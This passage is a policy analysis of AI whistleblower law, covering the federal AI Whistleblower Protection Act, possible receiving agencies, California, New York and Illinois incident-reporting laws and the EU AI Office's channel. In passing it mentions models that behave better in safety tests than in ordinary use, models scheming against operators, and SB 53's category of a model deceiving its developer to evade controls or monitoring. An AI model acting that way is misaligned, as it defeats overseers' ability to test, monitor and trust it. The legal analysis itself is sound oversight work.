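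The October guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA is a better fit, because a developer might be able to report the model's behaviour as a control incident or a near miss. However, the guidance is voluntary, and the researcher's managers could argue that a test result is not an incident. CISA would probably also need CAISI's help to judge the report.

The Energy Department's laboratories have the computers and scientists to study such a model, but no clear duty to do so. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would create that duty. It would require developers to take part in a department evaluation programme before releasing their most advanced models, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for refusing. The evaluations would cover loss of human control and models that scheme against their operators. The department would need to hire specialists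 in AI behaviour to run the programme.

CISA is the better choice for the engineer because its analysts deal with security flaws like the one she found and know how to approach a company about them. The Department of Energy is the safer choice for the tester with the weapon design. The researcher would have to hope that whichever agency she chose sent her report to someone who studies how models behave.

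## The case for several lawful receivers instead of one

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would forbid employers from punishing the engineer, the tester or the researcher for going to almost any regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress, without specifying which one they should choose.

### What someone could report

The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers two kinds of information, one of which is an "AI security vulnerability". This is any security failure or lapse that could let someone acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The technology must match or exceed what people generally consider state of the art at the time. A flaw in the security around a new frontier model's weights would qualify, but the same flaw probably would not if the model were several years old. A lapse counts even if it breaks no law and nobody has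 exploited it.

An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger". The danger must be to public safety, public health or national security, and come from developing, deploying or using AI.

| What someone discovers | Category | What the employer might dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor's workers can copy an unreleased model's weights | AI security vulnerability | Whether access that managers approved is a "lapse in security" |
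| Managers are hiding a test in which a model helped to design a biological weapon | AI violation | Whether the company's safeguards were an appropriate response |
| A model behaves better in safety tests than in ordinary use, and managers release it anyway | AI violation | Whether the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| A developer is ignoring a licence requirement on its model | AI violation | Whether the requirement applies |

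The researcher with the deceptive model has the weakest claim. Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not protect reports of highly speculative future harms, and her employer would describe her fears that way. But she would not have to prove the danger. Luskin writes that a whistleblower need only act in good faith, but the bill's text also requires her belief to be reasonable.

The bill protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so the tester might not be protected if he emailed a weapon design to people who were not cleared to read it. Federal trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, and the bill does not extend that immunity, so the engineer's employer could argue that she disclosed its secrets unlawfully and lost her protection. A court might reject that argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could settle the question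 by adding one sentence to the bill.

### Who could receive the report

The bill protects a report to any of these recipients:

- "the appropriate regulatory official" or the Attorney General;
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency;
- any member or committee of Congress;
- the person's supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

The last item would help the engineer before she contacted the government, because it would cover her original complaint to her manager. Section 1102.5 does not cover that complaint, since she has no violation to report.

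The list leaves out journalists and campaign groups, and it may also leave out some of the officials best able to help. BIS clearly qualifies, since it regulates exports and employs law enforcement agents. CAISI may not, because it tests models by agreement and has no power to make rules. The National Security Agency, which decides which models the June 2026 order covers, may not qualify either, because it is an intelligence agency. Read literally, the bill might not protect the engineer if she wrote to CAISI, even though it would protect her if she wrote to the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress could fix this by naming CAISI and any other office that evaluates frontier models.

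The bill creates no intake office and gives the recipients no money or staff to handle reports. It also does not require them to read a report, reply to it, or withhold the sender's name from her employer.

### If the employer retaliates

An engineer who was fired would first file a complaint with the Secretary of Labor, under procedures borrowed from an aviation safety law. She would have to show that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal, which is easier than showing that it was the main reason. The Labor Department would notify her employer and anyone else named in the complaint.

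If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill generally allows six years to file that lawsuit, but the aviation procedures govern the complaint that has to come first, so she may not have six years to begin.

If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Her employer could not use a contract to take these rights away or force her into private arbitration first.

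### Why an open list helps

If only one office can lawfully receive a disclosure, that office can bury it. An export control case shows why an informant might worry about this. Lau and colleagues summarise reporting by The New York Times that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected chip smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lawmakers criticised Commerce Secretary Lutnick for not acting sooner. Commerce added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies on 23 November 2026, about a month after the company became the subject of a national scandal.

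This does not prove that anyone suppressed the case. The Justice Department prosecutes smuggling, and Commerce says it followed proper procedure. But an informant would have had no way to tell a normal referral from a favour to a large company. If the law had protected her only when she spoke to Commerce, she would have risked her job by asking anyone else to look into it.

An open list also protects people who choose the wrong agency. Under an exclusive channel, if the engineer guessed wrong, she could lose the protection she needed when she was fired.

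The early history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies, suggests how much a technical limit can weaken whistleblower protection. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recount a complaint by Grassley and Senator Patrick Leahy that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many failed because the worker's employer was a private subsidiary of the public company. An exclusive channel would limit protection by whom the worker told rather than by who employed her, but a worker with an honest and useful report could still lose because of a legal distinction she had no reason to know about.

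### Congress as a receiver

Congress is the most important receiver if the executive branch has decided to ignore a problem or has caused it. Members do not answer to the president, and committees can hold hearings and compel witnesses to appear. A single member can also get results by asking questions in public, as Grassley did when he wrote to OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024.

Some members of Congress have long experience of protecting sources. *Grassley Celebrates Sunshine Week Highlights Righteous Fight for Transparency* (2026) credits Senator Grassley, by his own office's count, with helping to restore the careers of at least 16 whistleblowers in one year, at agencies including the FBI and the Internal Revenue Service. Those cases involved federal agencies, which depend on Congress for their budgets. A private developer that had fired an engineer would have less reason to rehire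 her at a senator's request.

Congress has serious weaknesses as a place to send technical secrets. There are 535 voting members, and a typical member's office probably has nobody who can judge a frontier model's test results. Members can also publish what they learn, as the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee did with the chip licensing records. That power is useful when an agency is hiding something, but it could be disastrous if the published material showed how to steal a model.

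Party politics is another risk. In May 2026, Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee criticised Grassley's work on behalf of FBI whistleblowers. He defended it in *Prepared Floor Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2026), calling their accusations "disgraceful and wrongful". The statement gives only his side, but such a dispute could harm a whistleblower whichever side was right. An engineer who wanted a vulnerability fixed quietly might find one party praising her and the other questioning her motives.

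The people the engineer relied on can also lose their positions after an election. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and replace the Republican committee chairs. A chairman she wrote to in December might lose the power to summon her employer before his staff had worked out what her report meant.

A permanent committee on AI could develop secure procedures and hire specialists, which would make it more like an intake office. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a select panel as of October. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI, lost the Democratic leadership contest on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who had not said whether he supported one.

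### What an exclusive channel would protect

Bullock and Arnold support limiting recipients to officials and people inside the company, as the bill does, because a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. A similar concern about leaks can justify allowing far fewer recipients. If three engineers find the same security flaw at a developer and report it separately to BIS, CISA and a senator, three computer systems will hold descriptions of how to reach the model's weights, and a thief needs to break into only the weakest. With one receiving office, the government could put its money into a single secure system and a small staff with the necessary clearances.

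A single office would also spot patterns more easily. If employees of three developers separately reported problems with the same contractor, an official who saw all three reports might suspect a foreign intelligence operation, while officials at different agencies who each saw one report might treat it as a minor complaint. The public would also know whom to blame if the office did nothing.

The political argument for a single receiver is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. It holds that developers might accept broad protection for disclosures about dangers that break no law if they knew exactly where their secrets would go. In mid-2025, however, Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition to the bill, which already had an open list of receivers. They also noted that Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, a critic of heavy regulation, had reacted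 favourably to the whistleblower protections in California's SB 53. An exclusive channel might therefore give up a great deal to meet an objection that the industry had not publicly pressed.

Allowing only one lawful receiver would also protect secrets less well than it seems to. The law would remove protection from people who sent information elsewhere, but it wouldn't physically stop them. An employee determined to embarrass the company might go to a newspaper anyway. The rule would mostly affect cautious people who wanted to obey the law, who are also the most likely to handle dangerous details carefully.

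The larger difficulty is choosing the agency, because an exclusive channel needs one that is secure, expert, independent and likely to survive, and no candidate meets all four conditions. If Congress had chosen CAISI at the start of 2026, the only protected route for disclosures would have been a centre that then lost one chosen director before he had finished joining and another within months.

### A default office with other routes open

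A compromise would make one office the default receiver while legally protecting people who disclosed to others on the bill's list. That office would have the encrypted form, the specialists and the duty to respond. The engineer would have an obvious place to start. Disclosing elsewhere would take longer, but she could still go to Congress if the office ignored her or she had good reason to distrust it.

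This arrangement keeps the main advantage of an open list, but how well it protects secrets depends on what people send to the other recipients. Congress could require that instructions for accessing model weights, details of a working attack and weapon designs go only to the default office's secure system. The engineer could still tell a senator that a contractor's workers were able to copy a model, without explaining how. Congress should also protect people who make honest mistakes about what to leave out, because otherwise the rule would frighten those it is meant to help.

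Developers might want the law to require employees to try the default office first. That would be reasonable for a slow-moving problem, but the office could delay an urgent warning by failing to answer. The requirement would also bring back the risk of a report being buried, at least until the waiting period ended.

The compromise would cost more than the bill, which needs no new staff outside the Labor Department. Congress would also have to debate the choice of agency, which the bill avoids. Still, the compromise seems better than either alternative. Most reports would probably go to the official channel because it would be the easiest to find, so the government would get much of the security and expertise of an exclusive channel without punishing people who had reason to avoid it.

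### When the recipient has no duty to act

Suppose the engineer writes to the Federal Trade Commission because she knows it investigates technology companies. Under the bill as written, her employer could not legally fire her for writing, because the commission is a regulatory agency. An official there reads her message, sees no sign that consumers were deceived, and closes the file.

The official has broken no duty under the bill, which does not require him to tell the engineer what he decided or to send her message to CISA. If he does try to help, he might forward the whole message to the developer for comment, and the bill does not forbid him to include her name. She would be protected from retaliation, but her manager would know who had complained.

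She could write to a second agency and then to a third, and the bill would protect each report. But she might wait a month each time before concluding that nobody would reply, and the weights would remain exposed throughout.

A duty to forward reports quickly would remove much of this danger. Any agency that received an AI security disclosure outside its field would have to send it to the default office within a day or two, tell the sender, and keep her name confidential unless she agreed otherwise. The forwarding agency would not need AI expertise, because its staff would only have to recognise what sort of report they had. Forwarding would probably have to be voluntary for Congress, since a member may have a report because its author distrusts the executive branch.

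### Proposed changes to the bill

Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative and CARMA, made the most detailed proposals of 2026. They want Congress to pass the bill, preferably in a stronger form.

They first object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that it has no precedent in federal whistleblower law and would make an employee show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. An employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. They would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger regardless of how the company responded, as the law does for federal employees.

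They overstate the burden a little, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably believes the response was inadequate, even if she is wrong. The phrase may also be useful because it discourages reports about dangers a company is already handling properly. But the employee may not know everything the company has done, which makes her belief easier to challenge. The change would help the researcher with the deceptive model more than the engineer, whose report about exposed weights falls under the other definition.

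Gitau and colleagues would also protect reports about violations of state AI laws, and add state regulators and attorneys general to the list of recipients. Without these changes, an employee who reported a breach of SB 53 could have no federal protection unless the breach was also a federal violation, a security vulnerability or a serious danger. The list would become more useful as states pass more AI laws, but more offices would hold sensitive reports.

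Another gap affects outside testers. The bill protects contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays the person, and developers often let independent organisations test their models without pay. A tester at one of these organisations might discover that the developer had published only the favourable results, yet the developer would not count as her employer. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would still leave out independent researchers who test public models without an agreement. Companies can suspend these researchers' accounts or sue them, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

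Both papers recommend that Congress ban agreements that discourage reporting, as well as make them unenforceable. The SEC already has such a rule for securities violations, and one case brought under it in fiscal year 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO finding that broad nondisclosure agreements deter employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. A ban would address this deterrent while the engineer was still deciding whether to report.

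The value of double back pay also depends on whether a court counts equity, because AI companies give much of their pay in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double back pay for a year would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Neither estimate includes shares the engineer had already earned, which she could probably recover under the bill. The proposed amendment would remove the uncertainty by stating that back pay includes equity.

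Other proposals would make retaliation riskier for the company:

- a fine of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, or $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion;
- prison terms of up to one year for individuals who deliberately retaliate, and up to five in the worst cases;
- a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a disclosure was retaliation, unless the employer could prove otherwise;
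- permission for workers on visas to stay and work in the country for up to two years, renewable while a complaint is pending.

The presumption addresses a common difficulty in proving why an employee was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to her objections. If those objections counted as protected disclosures, the proposed rule would require the company to produce evidence for its explanation.

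Gitau and colleagues would also protect people who went public when earlier reports had brought no adequate action within a reasonable time, when the danger was imminent and serious, or when official reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence. This protection would not cover classified information. The first condition would give agencies a reason to respond, since an ignored report could lawfully become a news story. But publicity could alert thieves, so it would be a poor substitute for requiring agencies to act. None of the amendments would create an intake office or include that requirement.

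### The bill in December 2026

The official record of the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) shows that Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 and that it was then referred to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Three Republicans, including Grassley, and three Democrats sponsored it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, supporting the bill. More than a year after it was introduced, *S. 1792*, on the tracking site Legisletter, still listed the referral as the latest action.

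Grassley then tried two ways to bypass the committee. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. By early December, there was no public sign that negotiators had accepted the amendment.

In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500. This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but any senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans from data center energy* explains in its account of another bill. The attempt evidently failed, since Legal 500 still described the whistleblower bill as pending on 5 November, without saying who had objected.

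On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a different AI bill, which would have required developers to install an emergency "kill switch", according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul argued that Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. The whistleblower bill imposes no requirements on AI products, so his objection is not evidence that he also stopped Grassley.

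The Senate bill and its House companion, H.R. 3460, will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress enacts them first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them under new numbers and start again in committee. Grassley can reintroduce the Senate bill in the new Senate, but he will be in the minority, and a Democratic chair will decide whether the committee takes it up. The defence bill amendment will also lapse unless the final defence law includes it. California's protections will stay in force because they do not depend on Congress.

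## State and European offices that take reports

California has required frontier developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). The European Union also takes incident reports from developers and has opened a channel for individuals who suspect an AI company of breaking EU rules.

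### California's two offices

California's SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). This duty applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). However, the state can penalise only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a developer with less revenue that hid an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

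The law also settles a question that BIS's proposed rule left open, because later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
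- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The first item leaves a large gap, because a developer would not have to tell Cal OES that a foreign intelligence service had copied its model's weights unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have to be reported either. Nobody is known to have been hurt, so OpenAI's duty to report would depend on whether its agents had deceived it in the way the fourth item describes, which lawyers could dispute.

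The 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. The 24-hour warning of an imminent danger goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. They are the closest equivalent in force to the quarterly reports BIS proposed, but they need not describe how a company protects its model weights. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where companies can file both kinds of report and members of the public can report incidents confidentially.

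An employee could mistake that portal for the right place to send a disclosure. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Cal OES is not on that list, so an employee who used its portal to warn of a danger that broke no law could lose the protection she would have had if she had called the Attorney General's hotline. If she reported a violation, section 1102.5 would probably still protect her.

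### Why the reports go to different places

SB 53 gives no reason for the division, but the two offices' work suggests one. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes incident reporting as a way to ensure the state tracks severe events and addresses them in time, which is an emergency office's job. An employee's disclosure may instead accuse the company of breaking the law. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53, and his office already ran a whistleblower hotline.

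This division is sensible for clear cases, but it can send conflicting accounts of the same incident to different offices. Suppose a company tells Cal OES that an intruder reached its model weights and that the company has closed the security hole, while a security engineer tells the Attorney General that the hole is still open. The state learns that the company's report is false only if someone compares the two. SB 53 allows but does not require both offices to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or an appropriate state agency.

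Before passing anything on, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. That list omits the employee's identity, though legislators evidently considered it elsewhere, because they barred the Attorney General from compromising an employee's confidentiality in his annual summary. The public cannot obtain either kind of report under the state's public records law, but that exemption does not stop one official from giving the employee's name to another.

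### The advice California partly followed

In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold urged the experts advising California's governor to recommend a secure hotline or office for AI whistleblowers, with procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on disclosures. They commented in their own names, not for the Institute for Law & AI. They argued that the ability to react quickly to new information is worth building in advance because nobody knows what risks future models will pose.

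California's SB 53 lets covered employees report through the Attorney General's existing hotline. It does not require anyone there to understand AI, acknowledge a report or decide within a set time whether to act. The law requires more of large developers, which must run an internal channel for anonymous disclosures and update the employee every month on the investigation. They must also share the disclosures each quarter with their officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

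Bullock and Arnold also wanted the state to protect employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a "substantial and specific danger", even if no law or company policy forbids what they report. SB 53 uses almost the same phrase but limits it to catastrophic risks. These must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If spies stole a model and directed its cyberattacks themselves, the damage might not count, however great.

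The engineer may have a better route, similar to the one the Great American AI Act would offer. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, which must cover how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. If her company's framework prohibited the contractor's access, she could report a violation to the Attorney General without showing that a catastrophe was likely, and the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million. Whether she could use this route would depend largely on how specifically the company had written its framework.

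If a company fired an employee who had made a disclosure protected by SB 53, she would have to show that the disclosure contributed to the decision. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. She could ask a court for temporary relief while the case continued, and the judge would have to consider whether her treatment might deter her colleagues from reporting. A contractor who made the same disclosure would have none of these protections, because SB 53 covers only employees.

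### New York's financial regulator

An early version of New York's RAISE Act, reproduced by CounselStack, sent incident reports to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. The final version sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Her complaint explains why the amendments brought the law closer to California's, but not why she preferred a financial regulator.

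The department has some relevant experience because it enforces a cybersecurity regulation, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* notes. Its staff already deal with companies that hold valuable data and are reluctant to discuss their weaknesses. But the RAISE Act extends the department's authority to AI developers outside finance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Experience with bank security does not prepare an examiner to judge whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

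From 1 January 2027, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the new office within 72 hours of determining, or learning enough to reasonably believe, that one has occurred. The definition of an incident is the same as California's. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reads the law as requiring this report even if the developer has already warned the police of an imminent danger.

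The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement must name the developer's major owners and three contacts, and be renewed at least every two years. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. The contacts may prove more useful than the penalty, because an official with an urgent warning would know whom to call.

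Registered developers will share the cost of running the office. The 2024 clearinghouse proposal estimated $8 million a year. At that cost, five developers splitting the bill equally would each pay $1.6 million. This gives New York a source of money that CAISI lacks, and because the charge is compulsory, developers cannot withhold it if they dislike the office's questions.

The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who disclose to a public body a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also covers many independent contractors. An engineer in New York could therefore be better protected than one in California. However, the New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) would not require the new office to review her report, a weakness the RAISE Act shares with the Great American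 AI Act.

The office can also write regulations, including additional reporting requirements. It might use this power to require reports of stolen weights before anyone is hurt, although a developer could object that the legislature chose a narrower definition.

### Illinois and the auditors' findings

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, both to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Covered employees may disclose to either office, so they avoid California's problem of a portal that belongs to the wrong office. They can also use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. The state's broader whistleblower law applies to everyone else.

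From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow the Act and their own safety frameworks. The auditor can see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the emergency agency and the Attorney General, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

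An auditor who reviewed the protection of the weights could find the contractor's access without the engineer's help. The state might still not learn of it, because the developer may redact whatever it must to protect its cybersecurity, likely including a description of who can copy the weights. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so lawmakers expected officials to hold some, but it gives officials no clear right to demand one. The auditor is also not among the people to whom an employee may make a protected disclosure.

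| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office receiving incident reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Officials to whom the AI law protects disclosures | Attorney General or a federal authority | None named | Emergency management agency, Attorney General or a federal authority |
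| Developers must register | No | From January 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

### The European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. The Commission opened the office's whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025. People can write in any official EU language, attach material in any format and withhold their names. The platform encrypts the exchange, and anonymous whistleblowers can return to read updates and answer officials' questions without identifying themselves. No American office described so far offers all of this to people reporting concerns about an AI developer's own security.

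The channel takes reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act, while the American proposals would also protect warnings about dangers that break no law. Because the Act forbids more than American law does, some of those dangers would be breaches in Europe. Article 55 requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

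What the engineer discovered could therefore breach European law even if her company had promised nothing about contractors. Her employer might reply that the Act governs models on the European market and that this one is unreleased. The researcher whose managers released a deceptive model would not face that objection if the company offered the model in Europe. She could argue that her managers had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk.

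The AI Office also receives companies' incident reports. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers, a company that suffers a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights, should send its first report within five days, even if nobody was injured. Officials in the AI Office can therefore compare a company's account with its employee's, while in California two offices would have to cooperate to do this. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

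The EU's whistleblowing directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026, eight months after the channel opened. Before then, people who used the channel had confidentiality, but could claim protection from retaliation only if the breach also fell under another area of EU law, such as product safety or privacy. The directive now protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, including when they report to an EU body.

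The directive would probably not help the engineer in California, because it works through the national laws of EU member states, and a California court would be unlikely to apply them to a dismissal there. Section 1102.5 does not cover breaches of European law, and the federal trade secret immunity does not cover disclosures to foreign officials, so sending technical details to Brussels could expose her to a lawsuit. The channel is much safer for a colleague doing the same job in the company's Paris or Dublin office.

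### No counts yet

None of these offices is known to have published a count of the incidents or disclosures it has received. Cal OES's portal page gives no figures. California's first summaries are due from January 2027, with Cal OES covering incidents and the Attorney General covering employees' reports. Both summaries must be anonymised and aggregated. New York and Illinois have no comparable record because their reporting systems are newer.

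A low number in California's first incident summary would be weak evidence that developers had kept their models safe, because the summary would leave out most thefts of weights. The Attorney General's figure on employees should be more informative. If hardly anyone has used the hotline after a full year, either few people had something to report or few trusted it.

### Whether a state office can judge national security

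After a report of stolen weights, someone has to work out who took them, what the thieves could do with the model, and whether other developers are at risk. Cal OES has some of the necessary contacts. It takes part in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a network through which state and local governments exchange warnings about cyber threats, and its AI portal is on the web page of the state's cybersecurity centre. The Illinois agency includes a homeland security office. Both agencies are better prepared to respond to an attack on a power grid than to assess whether an unreleased model could carry out such an attack.

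State offices also cannot search intelligence files for a contractor's links to a foreign government, and the three AI laws do not require their staff to hold security clearances. A tester whose transcript may contain a nuclear weapon design should not send it to any of these offices. New York's department seems the weakest of the three at judging such threats, though it is probably the strongest at making a large company answer letters and keep proper records.

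All three state laws allow a serious report to be referred to the federal government, but none specifies which federal office should receive it. A Cal OES official who decided that the engineer was right would face the same choice she did among BIS, CAISI, CISA and the rest, but without risking a job.

State offices have an advantage over every federal candidate. Their duties come from statutes that a president cannot revoke, whereas Trump revoked the order behind BIS's survey on his first day back in office. An employee who confides in the California Attorney General can also be fairly sure that the White House did not choose the person reading her message.

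### What federal pre-emption would do

Congress could still override these laws, and SB 53 expressly defers to federal law. A December 2025 executive order tried to limit state regulation of AI by threatening states' federal broadband funding, as Government Technology reported, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

California and New York have also prepared for a federal system that would not preempt their laws. Each may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer can then comply with the federal standard instead, but it must declare that choice to the state, and it breaks state law if it fails to meet the standard. A voluntary federal guideline could become binding this way. The October 2026 guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA would probably not qualify as it stands,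 because it covers AI agents that escape control but not the theft of weights.

New York would still require copies of the federal reports, sent at the same time. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits to count as equivalent. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but it would be hard to treat as equivalent because it has no legal force.

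Pre-emption by Congress would be more drastic, and its effect would depend on what replaced the state laws. If developers had to report to a federal office instead, as under the Great American AI Act, California employees could still use section 1102.5 to disclose a failure to report, because that failure would violate federal law. Officials would have one set of reports to protect instead of three. But if a later administration let the federal office weaken, the states could no longer demand the information themselves.

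If Congress overrode the state reporting duties without replacing them, hiding a critical safety incident might no longer violate any AI law, and employees who revealed it would lose the easiest basis for protection. SB 53's separate protection for warnings of catastrophic danger might survive, because it does not depend on the reporting duties and the Act keeps its valid parts in force if others are invalidated. A court would have to decide whether Congress meant to override employment rules as well as rules about AI models. Developers that sell in Europe would still have to report incidents to the AI Office in Brussels, but in the United States they might have to report only the cyber incidents covered by CISA's forthcoming rule.
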